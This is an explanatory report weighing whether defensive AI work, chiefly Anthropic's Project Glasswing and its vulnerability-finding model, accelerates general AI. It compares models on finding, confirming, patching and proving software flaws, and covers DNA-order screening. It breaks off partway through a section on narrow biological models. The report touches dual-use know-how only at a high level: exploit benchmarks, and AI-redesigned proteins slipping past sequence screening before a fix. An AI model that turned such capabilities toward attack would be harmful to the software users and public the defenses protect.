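# Whether Building AI for Defense Also Speeds Up General AI

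## What the question is and where it comes from

Defensive applications of artificial intelligence are uses meant to prevent, detect or repair harm, such as patching software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or forecasting a danger early enough to act on it. Small or old models do some of these jobs well, but others seem to need a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Work that makes a frontier model better at defense may also make it better at everything else, or speed up the development of its successor. People who fear that general AI already advances faster than anyone can learn to control it see that as a drawback. Writers on technological risk have argued over versions of this trade-off since 2002, mostly in the abstract.

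### Project Glasswing

The question became pressing on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. Instead, it would give selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers acquired similar tools. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

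Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists several kinds of partners: cloud and software companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft), hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia), security firms (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks), a bank (JPMorganChase) and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By then the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

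Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By May 22 Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This was partly because the customary 90 days for a fix had barely begun, but some maintainers also asked the company to slow its reports because they could not keep up. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the project's members into a wider scheme for vetted security professionals. Two days later, when announcing further programs for infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

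The origin of the skill links this episode to general AI progress. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its security ability to its coding and reasoning. A companion page from Anthropic calls that ability "a direct result of that broader capability". If this is right, the best bug-finder at any given time will tend to be the best general programmer, and demand for better bug-finders becomes demand for better general models. A developer's account of its own product is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and it doesn't show how many flaws a weaker model would have caught. On the launch page, Anthropic argues for patching software but also presents the arrival of these skills as another reason for the United States and its allies to stay ahead in building models and keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

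### Using, adapting and training

"Building AI for defense" can refer to three acts, and the debate often merges them.

Defenders can use an existing model without changing it, as Mozilla did when it ran Mythos Preview on the code of its Firefox browser and fixed 271 vulnerabilities. They can also adapt a model, either by training it a little further on examples of the task or by building a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Glasswing produced much of this second kind of work. For example, Anthropic now offers security teams a scaffold that maps a body of code, sends subagents to scan its parts, sorts what they find and writes the reports. Finally, a developer can train a stronger model, as Anthropic did before Glasswing had any partners.

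These acts have different results. Using a model gets software patched for a fee. Adapting one produces tools, data and perhaps an altered model, any of which may serve other purposes. Training a stronger general model produces something that can do many jobs besides defense. So the complaint that Glasswing speeds up AI is hard to assess until the person making it says which act is at fault. Any effect that training Mythos Preview had on the pace of AI had already occurred when the first partner logged in. A company's decision to scan its code with the model can't change whether the model exists, though revenue from many such companies may affect what its developer trains next.

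Work done to adapt an existing model can also help train a new one. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends several ways to make a useful application arrive sooner: collecting data for the task, devising ways to grade performance, building scaffolds, directing computing power to it, and removing barriers to adoption. A large developer can train its next general model with the same data and grading methods that a small team uses to tune an existing one. Forethought notes that good metrics speed progress on whatever they measure, because they allow automated learning and give developers a target. Anthropic has supported two new benchmarks of skill at exploiting software flaws, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Their stated purpose is to track what models can do, but a developer could also train against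 tests of this kind.

### Spillover and dual use

In this report, spillover means a gain in general capability, or faster progress in it, caused by work done for a defensive purpose. General capability is ability that applies across many tasks, such as reasoning, coding and carrying out long plans. Dual use is the separate worry that attackers can use a defender's tool for their own ends. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use", since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

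A project can have either problem without the other. Suppose a laboratory builds a narrow model, one trained on a single kind of data, that predicts which mutations would let a virus evade a vaccine. Vaccine designers would want it, and so might someone making a weapon. But the model cannot write code or plan, and it brings general AI hardly any closer. Suppose instead that a company trains a general model on thousands of long patching jobs and keeps it internal, so attackers gain nothing from it. If this training also improves the model at other long jobs, the company has a better general model, which it can use to help build the next one.

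Dual use and spillover also call for different remedies. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public was a response to dual use and could gain some time, but it did not undo any spillover and may have added to it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of the episode and its policy consequences, argues that shutting Chinese companies out makes it more important for them to keep up with American ones, including by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It also predicts that the episode will give China more reason to negotiate over AI security, so the restriction's net effect on the pace of AI is unclear.

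### Four ideas, 2002 to 2025

The founding idea, differential technological development, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom reasoned that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or huge industrial plants, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered developments that help attack and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them.

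Bostrom thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was dangerous, but that humanity would have to face that danger at some point whatever it did. He did not include general AI among the technologies to delay, because getting superintelligence early would help against other threats. For instance, it could shorten the period between the first destructive nanotechnology and an adequate defense, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. On this reasoning, spillover from defensive work into general AI could even be welcome. Anyone who considers the spillover harmful has to reject some part of the argument, most plausibly the assumption that superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it comes. That assumption fails if extra years of preparation would reduce the danger, since an early arrival would leave less time to prepare.

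Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* whether research meant to make AI safe also makes it more capable. They count efforts against malicious uses of AI as safety research, so the question also applies to defensive applications. A researcher trying to improve a model's score on a safety measure may raise that score alone, or may raise it by making the model more intelligent in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second result a "capabilities externality", and it is easy to produce by accident. For example, training a model on user preferences may be meant to teach it human values, but it tends to make the model smarter because users prefer smarter models. Similarly, making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest or only making it right more often, which is an improvement in general capability.

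Hendrycks and Mazeika do not claim that safety and capability always rise together. More accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but researchers have found methods that improve the flagging without raising accuracy much. Hendrycks and Mazeika say capability has mixed effects on safety, rather than being bad in itself, so they want researchers to measure both.

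Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized the defensive half of Bostrom's idea under the name "d/acc". His *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed d/acc in response to enthusiasts who wanted to speed up technology of every kind. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin credited the core idea to earlier writing on differential technology development. His *d/acc: one year later* (2025) restated the aim as building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power, and it argued that dropping any part causes problems. Without a preference for defense, a world that favors attackers stays in constant danger of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector. If decentralization is missing, the central authority can become the source of risk.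 If acceleration is missing, people lose the benefits of technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

Glasswing only partly fits this program. It is defensive, but one company chose who received the model, and Just Security expects such arrangements to concentrate responsibility for security in a few large firms. The label def/acc, which drops the demand for decentralization, suits it better. Many of Buterin's examples, such as air filters, wastewater monitoring and cryptographic proofs of identity, do not need a frontier model, so d/acc as he describes it can make considerable progress with little spillover. Buterin found the criticism from people in AI safety most compelling. They doubt there is enough time left for defensive work alone to suffice, and he turns to regulation in his reply.

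In its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought brought the idea back to AI itself by distinguishing between speeding up an application and speeding up a paradigm, the underlying way of building AI systems. A forecasting tool or a screening system for pathogens is an application. An example of choosing a paradigm is favoring language models inside scaffolds over agents trained from end to end because people can more easily see what the scaffolded ones are doing. Forethought suspects that pushing a paradigm may speed up AI overall more than working on particular applications. It also admits that the distinction is blurry, since an application of one generation sometimes becomes the foundation of the next. A scaffold for scanning code could plausibly become such a foundation, because much of what it does (dividing a large job, running many agents, checking their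 work) has little to do with security.

Over these two decades, the program mostly dropped the aim of slowing dangerous technologies. Bostrom wanted to slow some technologies and speed up others. Buterin's first essay proposed no specific way to slow dangerous AI, and Forethought considers slowing less promising than speeding up, partly because one group can build a useful tool alone, while delay usually needs wide agreement. Focusing on speeding up is sensible for a small organization, but it makes spillover matter more, because a program that only accelerates has nothing to offset the general AI progress it causes by mistake.

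### How defensive work could change the pace

A defensive project could speed up progress in general AI in several ways. Training for defense may transfer, so that the model also improves on tasks it never practiced. The project may produce scaffolds, datasets and tests that other developers can use for other purposes. It may also bring in money. Anthropic, for example, has announced that Mythos Preview will cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output once the Glasswing credits run out. A striking success may attract investors and imitators, and rival companies and governments may hurry to match a system they cannot get. But a defensive project could also slow general progress by drawing talented people away from work on general AI.

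Using an existing model for defense can speed up general AI only through money, attention and rivalry. Adapting a model can also do so through reusable tools, and through transfer if the adaptation changes the model itself. Training a stronger general model can do so through all of these routes. Forethought judges that applications far from the core of AI research, such as negotiation tools, affect the pace of AI only through excitement and the pull on talent, and that the net effect is very small. This judgment is reasonable, but no measurements support it. It applies poorly to software security, which depends on programming, a skill AI developers also use to build AI.

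Anyone judging a defensive project can start by finding the weakest model that does the task well enough, because a job that an older or narrow model can do is no reason to train a stronger one. If the project does involve training, they can then look at the evidence on whether the gains stay within the task. The next questions are whether the project brings in enough money to change what developers build, whether its protection outweighs its spillover into general AI, and whether another design would give similar protection with less spillover. Protection and spillover should each be compared with what would have happened without the project. Whether the need for defense can justify training ever stronger models should come last, since the answer depends on all the others.

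## Which software defense tasks need a frontier model

Securing a program involves searching the code, recognizing flaws, confirming that they are real and writing repairs. For the most critical code, it may also involve proving that certain flaws are absent. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so finding the weakest adequate model requires considering each task separately.

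### How to test a stage

Recall and precision both matter at most stages. Recall is the share of real flaws that a model finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Recall alone means little, because a model that flags every line of code has perfect recall. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either one is low.

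False positives, or warnings about flaws that don't exist, are common when scanning a large program. Suppose a scanner examines 35,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the other files, somebody will have to check about 360 warnings to find the ten real ones.

A good test includes code that developers have already repaired, because a model that merely recognizes risky-looking code will flag the repaired version too. It also repeats each run, since the same model can catch a flaw once and miss it the next time. And it gives every model the same scaffold and budget, which few public comparisons with Mythos Preview have done.

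Whether a task needs a frontier model also depends on the kind of flaw. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data, often cause a crash that automated tools can detect. Logic bugs break the program's own rules while it otherwise runs normally, for instance by showing one customer another's records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for. Most of the evidence that small models can find flaws concerns memory errors.

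### Recognizing a flaw in isolated code

Within two days of the Mythos Preview announcement, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security startup AISLE, challenged it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort extracted the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase the model and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single request and no tools.

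The first flaw had been in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, for 17 years. It was a textbook mistake: the code copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the data would fit. All eight models spotted it. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The second was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Recognizing it requires a model to work out what happens when a number exceeds its maximum value and wraps around. The models' results differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained the whole fault and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD adopted. Kimi K2, a larger open-weight model, got most of the analysis right. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

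Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of Java that looks like it has a classic database flaw but is safe, because the program discards the user's input before using it. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified the code as safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of OpenAI's larger models did not. GPT-OSS-120b, which stood out in the OpenBSD test, also failed. This suggests that a model's price or general ability is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task, and that a team should test several models, though one toy puzzle can't show that small models are better at security.

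AISLE sells a rival system for finding and repairing flaws, built on models from several developers. It benefits if customers conclude, as Fort argues, that the system around a model matters more than access to Mythos. The design of the tests is a larger problem. A kernel, the core of an operating system, has millions of lines of code, so picking out the right function is already much of the work of finding a flaw. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, adds that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked. Fort's experiments show that once something has narrowed the search, even a very small model can recognize a simple flaw, and at least one small model can recognize a subtle one. He acknowledges that they don't show open models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own.

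### Searching a whole codebase

Semgrep's researchers removed some of that help. They gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. Three were leading closed models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source contenders. No model gave a completely correct account of either flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts.

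When the researchers gave the models only the faulty function, all three closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen did so in seven of eight attempts. Narrowing the search therefore helped more than switching from an open model to a closed one. Semgrep sells tools that narrow searches, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the published results for each attempt support the claim.

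*System Over Model*, Fort's follow-up, describes a deliberately simple scanner that automates the narrowing. The scanner sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, which first writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code for text, and discards those it judges to be false. The model does not choose what to examine next or run any code.

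Fort ran this scanner on FreeBSD's kernel for ten hours using GPT-5.4 nano, which was OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the review, and Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones more closely. Several were real, including a memory error that had apparently been in the networking code for 26 years. At the time of writing, FreeBSD's security team was still assessing that error's severity, and the maintainer of another component had confirmed a different bug. The scan and all the accompanying tests cost less than $100.

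This is much better evidence than the first set of tests because nobody told the model where to look. But Fort doesn't report how many of the top 30 to 40 were false positives, and the final check relied on people and on assistants that were probably running stronger models. He also expects such a simple scanner to miss many complex logic bugs and most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He doesn't report that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw, either.

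Both companies tried GPT-5.4 on the FreeBSD file, so their results give a rough measure of how much the scaffold contributed. With Semgrep's plain prompt, the model picked out the right function in two of eight attempts. In Fort's scanner, it detected the flaw in all three attempts. The comparison is only rough because there were few attempts and the companies scored them differently.

Public models may also have been able to find the subtler flaw, given a suitable method. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, the security company Vidoc describes running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold that reviews code in chunks. A secondhand summary, *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, reports that both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and that Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three. Both models now have several successors.

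### What Mythos Preview added

Mythos Preview may still have been better. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and reached different conclusions about discovery (finding flaws) and exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

The advance on exploits was large. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic reports a larger gap on flaws from the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a smaller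 gap on a simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 attack steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

These mostly measure attack capability. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index deals explicitly with defense. Defenders have some use for exploits, mainly to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and to judge how urgent it is, but a seven-month lead in building exploits does not imply an equal lead in securing software.

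Vulnerability discovery was harder to measure because all the benchmarks for finding flaws in source code had become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations. The number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, while the Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview.

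Spending rose at the same time, however. The Glasswing partners had Anthropic's credits to spend, and OpenAI had a defensive program of its own. Suppose a company spends $10,000 searching with an old model and finds 10 flaws, then spends $100,000 the next year with a new model and finds 80. The new model looks eight times as good. But the old model might have found 60 with the larger budget, in which case most of the increase came from the money. The published counts can't separate the two effects, because that would require running both models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

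Two months before Glasswing, Anthropic told Axios that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

The best-known disappointment came from a scan of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on about 178,000 lines of code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty non-security bugs, with hardly any false positives.

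Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the preceding eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools, but he noted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. The scan therefore tested whether Mythos Preview could find what they had missed, and it found little. The result doesn't show how the models would compare on code that nobody had scanned, or whether curl had many bugs left to find.

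In August 2026, Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, tested models on a different kind of flaw, access-control flaws, which let a user reach data that belongs to someone else. Mythos found 20 of the 144 real flaws in four codebases, a recall of 13.9%, with a precision of 80%. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, had slightly higher recall and precision and cost $4.29 per run. The comparison cannot show which model is better, because Mythos ran inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored Mythos's answers by a different method.

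The fairer comparison is between the models that ran with a standard prompt. Among these, Claude Opus 5 found more of the flaws than the best open-weight model, Kimi K3 (38.2% versus 24.4%), but still missed most of them. Changing the scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol altered its recall by a factor of 6.5, a bigger difference than Semgrep saw between any two models. More elaborate scaffolds don't always work better, though. When Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, the simplest worked best.

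### Ruling out false positives

Small models have more trouble recognizing sound code than finding flaws. After a critic pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort gave both the faulty and repaired versions to six models, three times each. The models caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version but cleared the repaired version in only 6 of 18. GPT-OSS-120b cleared it every time. Three models, including GPT-OSS-20b, failed to clear it in any run and invented technical reasons why it was still unsafe.

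Most of this weakness disappeared inside Fort's scanner, which uses rounds of skeptical review. For the three models in both experiments, correct verdicts on the repaired code rose from five of nine to eight of nine, while detection of the real flaw fell from nine of nine to six of nine. Some of that fall may reflect a harder task, since the scanner had to deal with a file of 1,653 lines. But one would also expect a fall from a stricter filter, which throws out some real flaws along with the false ones.

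An independent researcher who writes as clearbluejar reran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that the known flaw was missing from the final list in the first full run with each model. These failures were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant step, Gemma 4 31B caught the flaw in 17 of 17 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14.

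Repeated runs did not eliminate the false positives. Gemma's first run had produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but when clearbluejar checked them all against the source code, only one was a real defect. In an added stage, the same model then checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five and kept the known FreeBSD flaw in all five trials. The five remaining findings still needed checking by hand, which a person can do in an afternoon.

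A frontier model probably does offer something extra here. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mostly in fewer false positives and better judgment of severity, and attributes part of this to its skill with exploits. A working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, found 2,000 bugs in its systems and described the false-positive rate as better than that of human testers.

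That evidence comes from reports that had already gone through some filtering. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that without the rate of false alarms in the model's raw output, nobody can tell whether the showcased examples are typical. Three of the five curl findings that Mythos Preview labeled confirmed were wrong. The advantage is plausible, but its value depends on how scarce reviewers' time is. A team with two volunteers would gain more from a list with fewer false alarms than a company with a large security staff would.

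### Narrow models

A defender who doesn't want to depend on a large general model can train a small one for the task, as Nie, Li and colleagues did in *VulnLLM-R* (2025). They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and trained it to reason about code by imitating two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

Their training data came from about 13,000 samples of flawed and sound code, some of it repaired. The two larger models wrote out their reasoning on each sample, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. When both models kept failing on a sample, the researchers added hints about that type of flaw and asked again, which produced about 30% more usable data. They then trained the small model on shortened versions of the reasoning so it would answer quickly.

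VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 score than both of its teachers and two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on test sets in Python, C/C++ and Java. Nie and colleagues estimate that the commercial models are at least 30 times larger. VulnLLM-R did well in Java without having trained on it. The researchers then built a scaffold that gives a model each function along with related code, and tested the models on five whole projects. In this scaffold, VulnLLM-R found about as many flaws as the commercial models, with fewer false positives. In one project, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. VulnLLM-R also found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of popular software.

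This result does not establish that VulnLLM-R outperforms frontier models in general. The commercial models in the comparison date from early 2025. VulnLLM-R covers a limited set of languages and types of flaw, raises false alarms when it lacks context, and misses some flaws that arise from distant parts of a program. It also depends on general AI, since it learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and its use of tools from o3. But those models already existed, so making VulnLLM-R did not require anyone to train a stronger one.

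A specialized model's high score may not show that it can tell flawed code from repaired code. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues trained five models to detect flaws. The models scored well when the sound code in the test was unrelated to the flawed code, but those trained only to give an answer raised many false alarms when it was the repaired version of the same code. They had apparently learned what vulnerable code tends to look like. Training models on written-out reasoning, as VulnLLM-R's developers did, reduced the false alarms, but the models then missed more real flaws. A buyer of a narrow detector should therefore ask for its results on pairs of flawed and repaired code.

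### Writing the patch

A patch has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else, and the people who maintain the software have to accept it. Automated tests can confirm that the input that used to crash the program no longer does, and that the program still passes its other tests. They can't easily show that the patch repairs the underlying mistake or fits the rest of the code.

The largest public trial of automatic patching was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help on real open-source projects containing planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. The teams combined conventional testing tools with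 commercial models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those models were strong in 2025 but are older now, so a good deal of patching is clearly possible without today's frontier models.

It is unclear how small a model can be and still repair flaws, because researchers have tested small models far more on detection than on repair. GPT-OSS-120b proposed a correct fix for the OpenBSD flaw, but that is a single success on a function that Fort had already isolated. Experience with stronger tools is also mixed. Stenberg writes that AI tools can often suggest a patch for what they find, but that it usually isn't a complete fix.

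Patching is also where a better model may matter least to the final result. Glasswing's reports were already coming in faster than repairs, and there were too few people to check them and to design and release patches. A stronger model would ease that shortage if its patches needed less review, but would worsen it if it only produced more reports.

### Proving code correct

Formal verification goes further than testing by mathematically proving that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. An engineer writes the statement, someone writes the proof, and a separate program checks each step. This suits unreliable models because the checker rejects a faulty proof however convincing it sounds. People still have to make sure the statement covers what they care about and the mathematical description of the computer matches the real one.

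Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's account of the project (2026), the team converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that no input up to a certain size could cause a failure, whereas a fuzz test can try only some of those inputs.

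The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, OpenNET reports. The guarantees apply only to 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of Linux on RISC-V chips, so they don't show that every way of using a library is safe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

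Claude wrote the proofs, but the project still took human effort, and its announcement lists fifteen authors. The human share is clearer in *lf-lean*, another Theorem project, in which the company asked frontier models to translate 1,276 statements from a textbook on verification into another proof language and prove each translation correct. The models did 97% on their own. Theorem's staff solved six extremely hard statements by hand, which took about two days of work, and the models then finished the rest.

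Experts had a larger role in an earlier trial by the verification company Galois. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could complete many complex steps but needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole proof. Experts were still involved in a proof that Malte Leip of the security firm Zellic announced in October 2026, which covers the behavior of a complete program on x86 chips, the kind in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* describes the method as combining frontier models with expert guidance.

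Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, used proofs to verify critical parts of its software and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, as it explains in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*. For sufficiently important code, a more rigorous method may therefore achieve more than a stronger model.

Proving is the stage most likely to need a frontier model, because it involves long chains of reasoning about code and the successes at scale come from frontier models. That could change quickly. A weaker model can fail many times with no risk except cost, since a checker rejects invalid proofs, and the models that wrote these proofs will soon be older models. Defenders could then use them to verify much more software without anyone training a successor.

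### The stages compared

In the table below, a model "suffices" for a stage if it has completed that stage at least once in a published test. This is a low bar, so a team would need to repeat the test on its own code.

| Stage | Weakest model shown to suffice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a whole codebase | GPT-5.4 nano in a simple scaffold, for memory errors | Fort found real bugs in FreeBSD's kernel for under $100, but people and coding assistants checked the top 30 to 40 findings |
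| Spotting a simple flaw in isolated code | GPT-OSS-20b (3.6 billion active parameters) | All eight models in Fort's test caught the FreeBSD flaw |
| Spotting a subtle flaw in isolated code | GPT-OSS-120b (5.1 billion active parameters) | It fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in one attempt, with a prompt that Semgrep considers too revealing |
| Ruling out false positives | GPT-OSS-120b on one repaired function; smaller models need extra checks | It was right in three of three runs; clearbluejar cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five with an added stage |
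| Writing the patch | GPT-OSS-120b for one flaw; commercial models of 2025 for many | One correct proposal in Fort's test; 43 planted flaws patched in DARPA's 2025 final |
| Proving code correct | Frontier models of 2026, with expert help | Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries; 97% of Theorem's textbook translation |

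## Which biological defense and forecasting tasks need a frontier model

Most stages of software defense involve reading or writing code, which general models do well. Biological defense tasks vary more in how much AI they need. Air filters and stockpiles need none, and screening DNA orders needs little. Narrow models handle some kinds of detection and design. Scientists have begun to use research agents for open-ended work. These agents are general models in scaffolds, software that lets the models read papers, propose explanations and plan experiments. They are the main reason a biologist might want the newest model. Forecasting, which helps people prepare for many kinds of danger, also relies on general models.

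### Protection that needs little or no AI

An air filter removes airborne viruses whether or not anyone has identified them, and a stockpile of masks is useful on the first day of an outbreak. Such measures matter because attackers have several advantages in biology, which Moulange describes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, drawing on work from the research organization RAND. A pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. One vial of a pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. An attacker who fails can also try again.

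Stronger AI models do little about the first two problems, which come from the cost and time of making and moving goods. They might help with the variety of pathogens by speeding up vaccine design for each new pathogen. But equipment that works against many pathogens at once makes fast vaccine design less important.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies screen for the genes of toxins and dangerous viruses with software that compares each order with known sequences and flags close matches. This is mostly a database search. AI tools for protein design could defeat it, because they can rewrite a protein's sequence so that the protein may still work but the sequence no longer closely matches known ones.

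In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness and partly fixed it. They worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, and tested the screening software on AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Thousands of these sequences got through. The team and the software's suppliers then updated the threat databases and adjusted the software. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

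These percentages describe computer predictions, and it is unclear how the redesigned proteins would behave in reality, so some of the missed sequences may be harmless. The fix did not require a frontier model. Narrow design tools created the problem, and better databases and matching software solved most of it.

Some of the remaining weaknesses lie outside the software. A laboratory with its own benchtop machine can turn a design into a protein without placing an order, and a more capable model would not prevent this. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, a coauthor of the study, points to customer screening by the makers of these machines.

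Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that off-the-shelf chatbots will not screen DNA orders, so governments should fund models built for the purpose. He reports no test of a chatbot on this task. A general model might well help staff investigate a suspicious customer, but that is a small part of the work, and older models can already search and summarize documents.

### Narrow biological models

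A city's sewage contains genetic material from the microbes its residents carry, so sequencing it could reveal a new pathogen early in an outbreak. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model built to help with this. The model was trained on over 1.5 trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) from wastewater, mainly from cities in California and Missouri. Training used 32 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny cluster by the standards of frontier AI.

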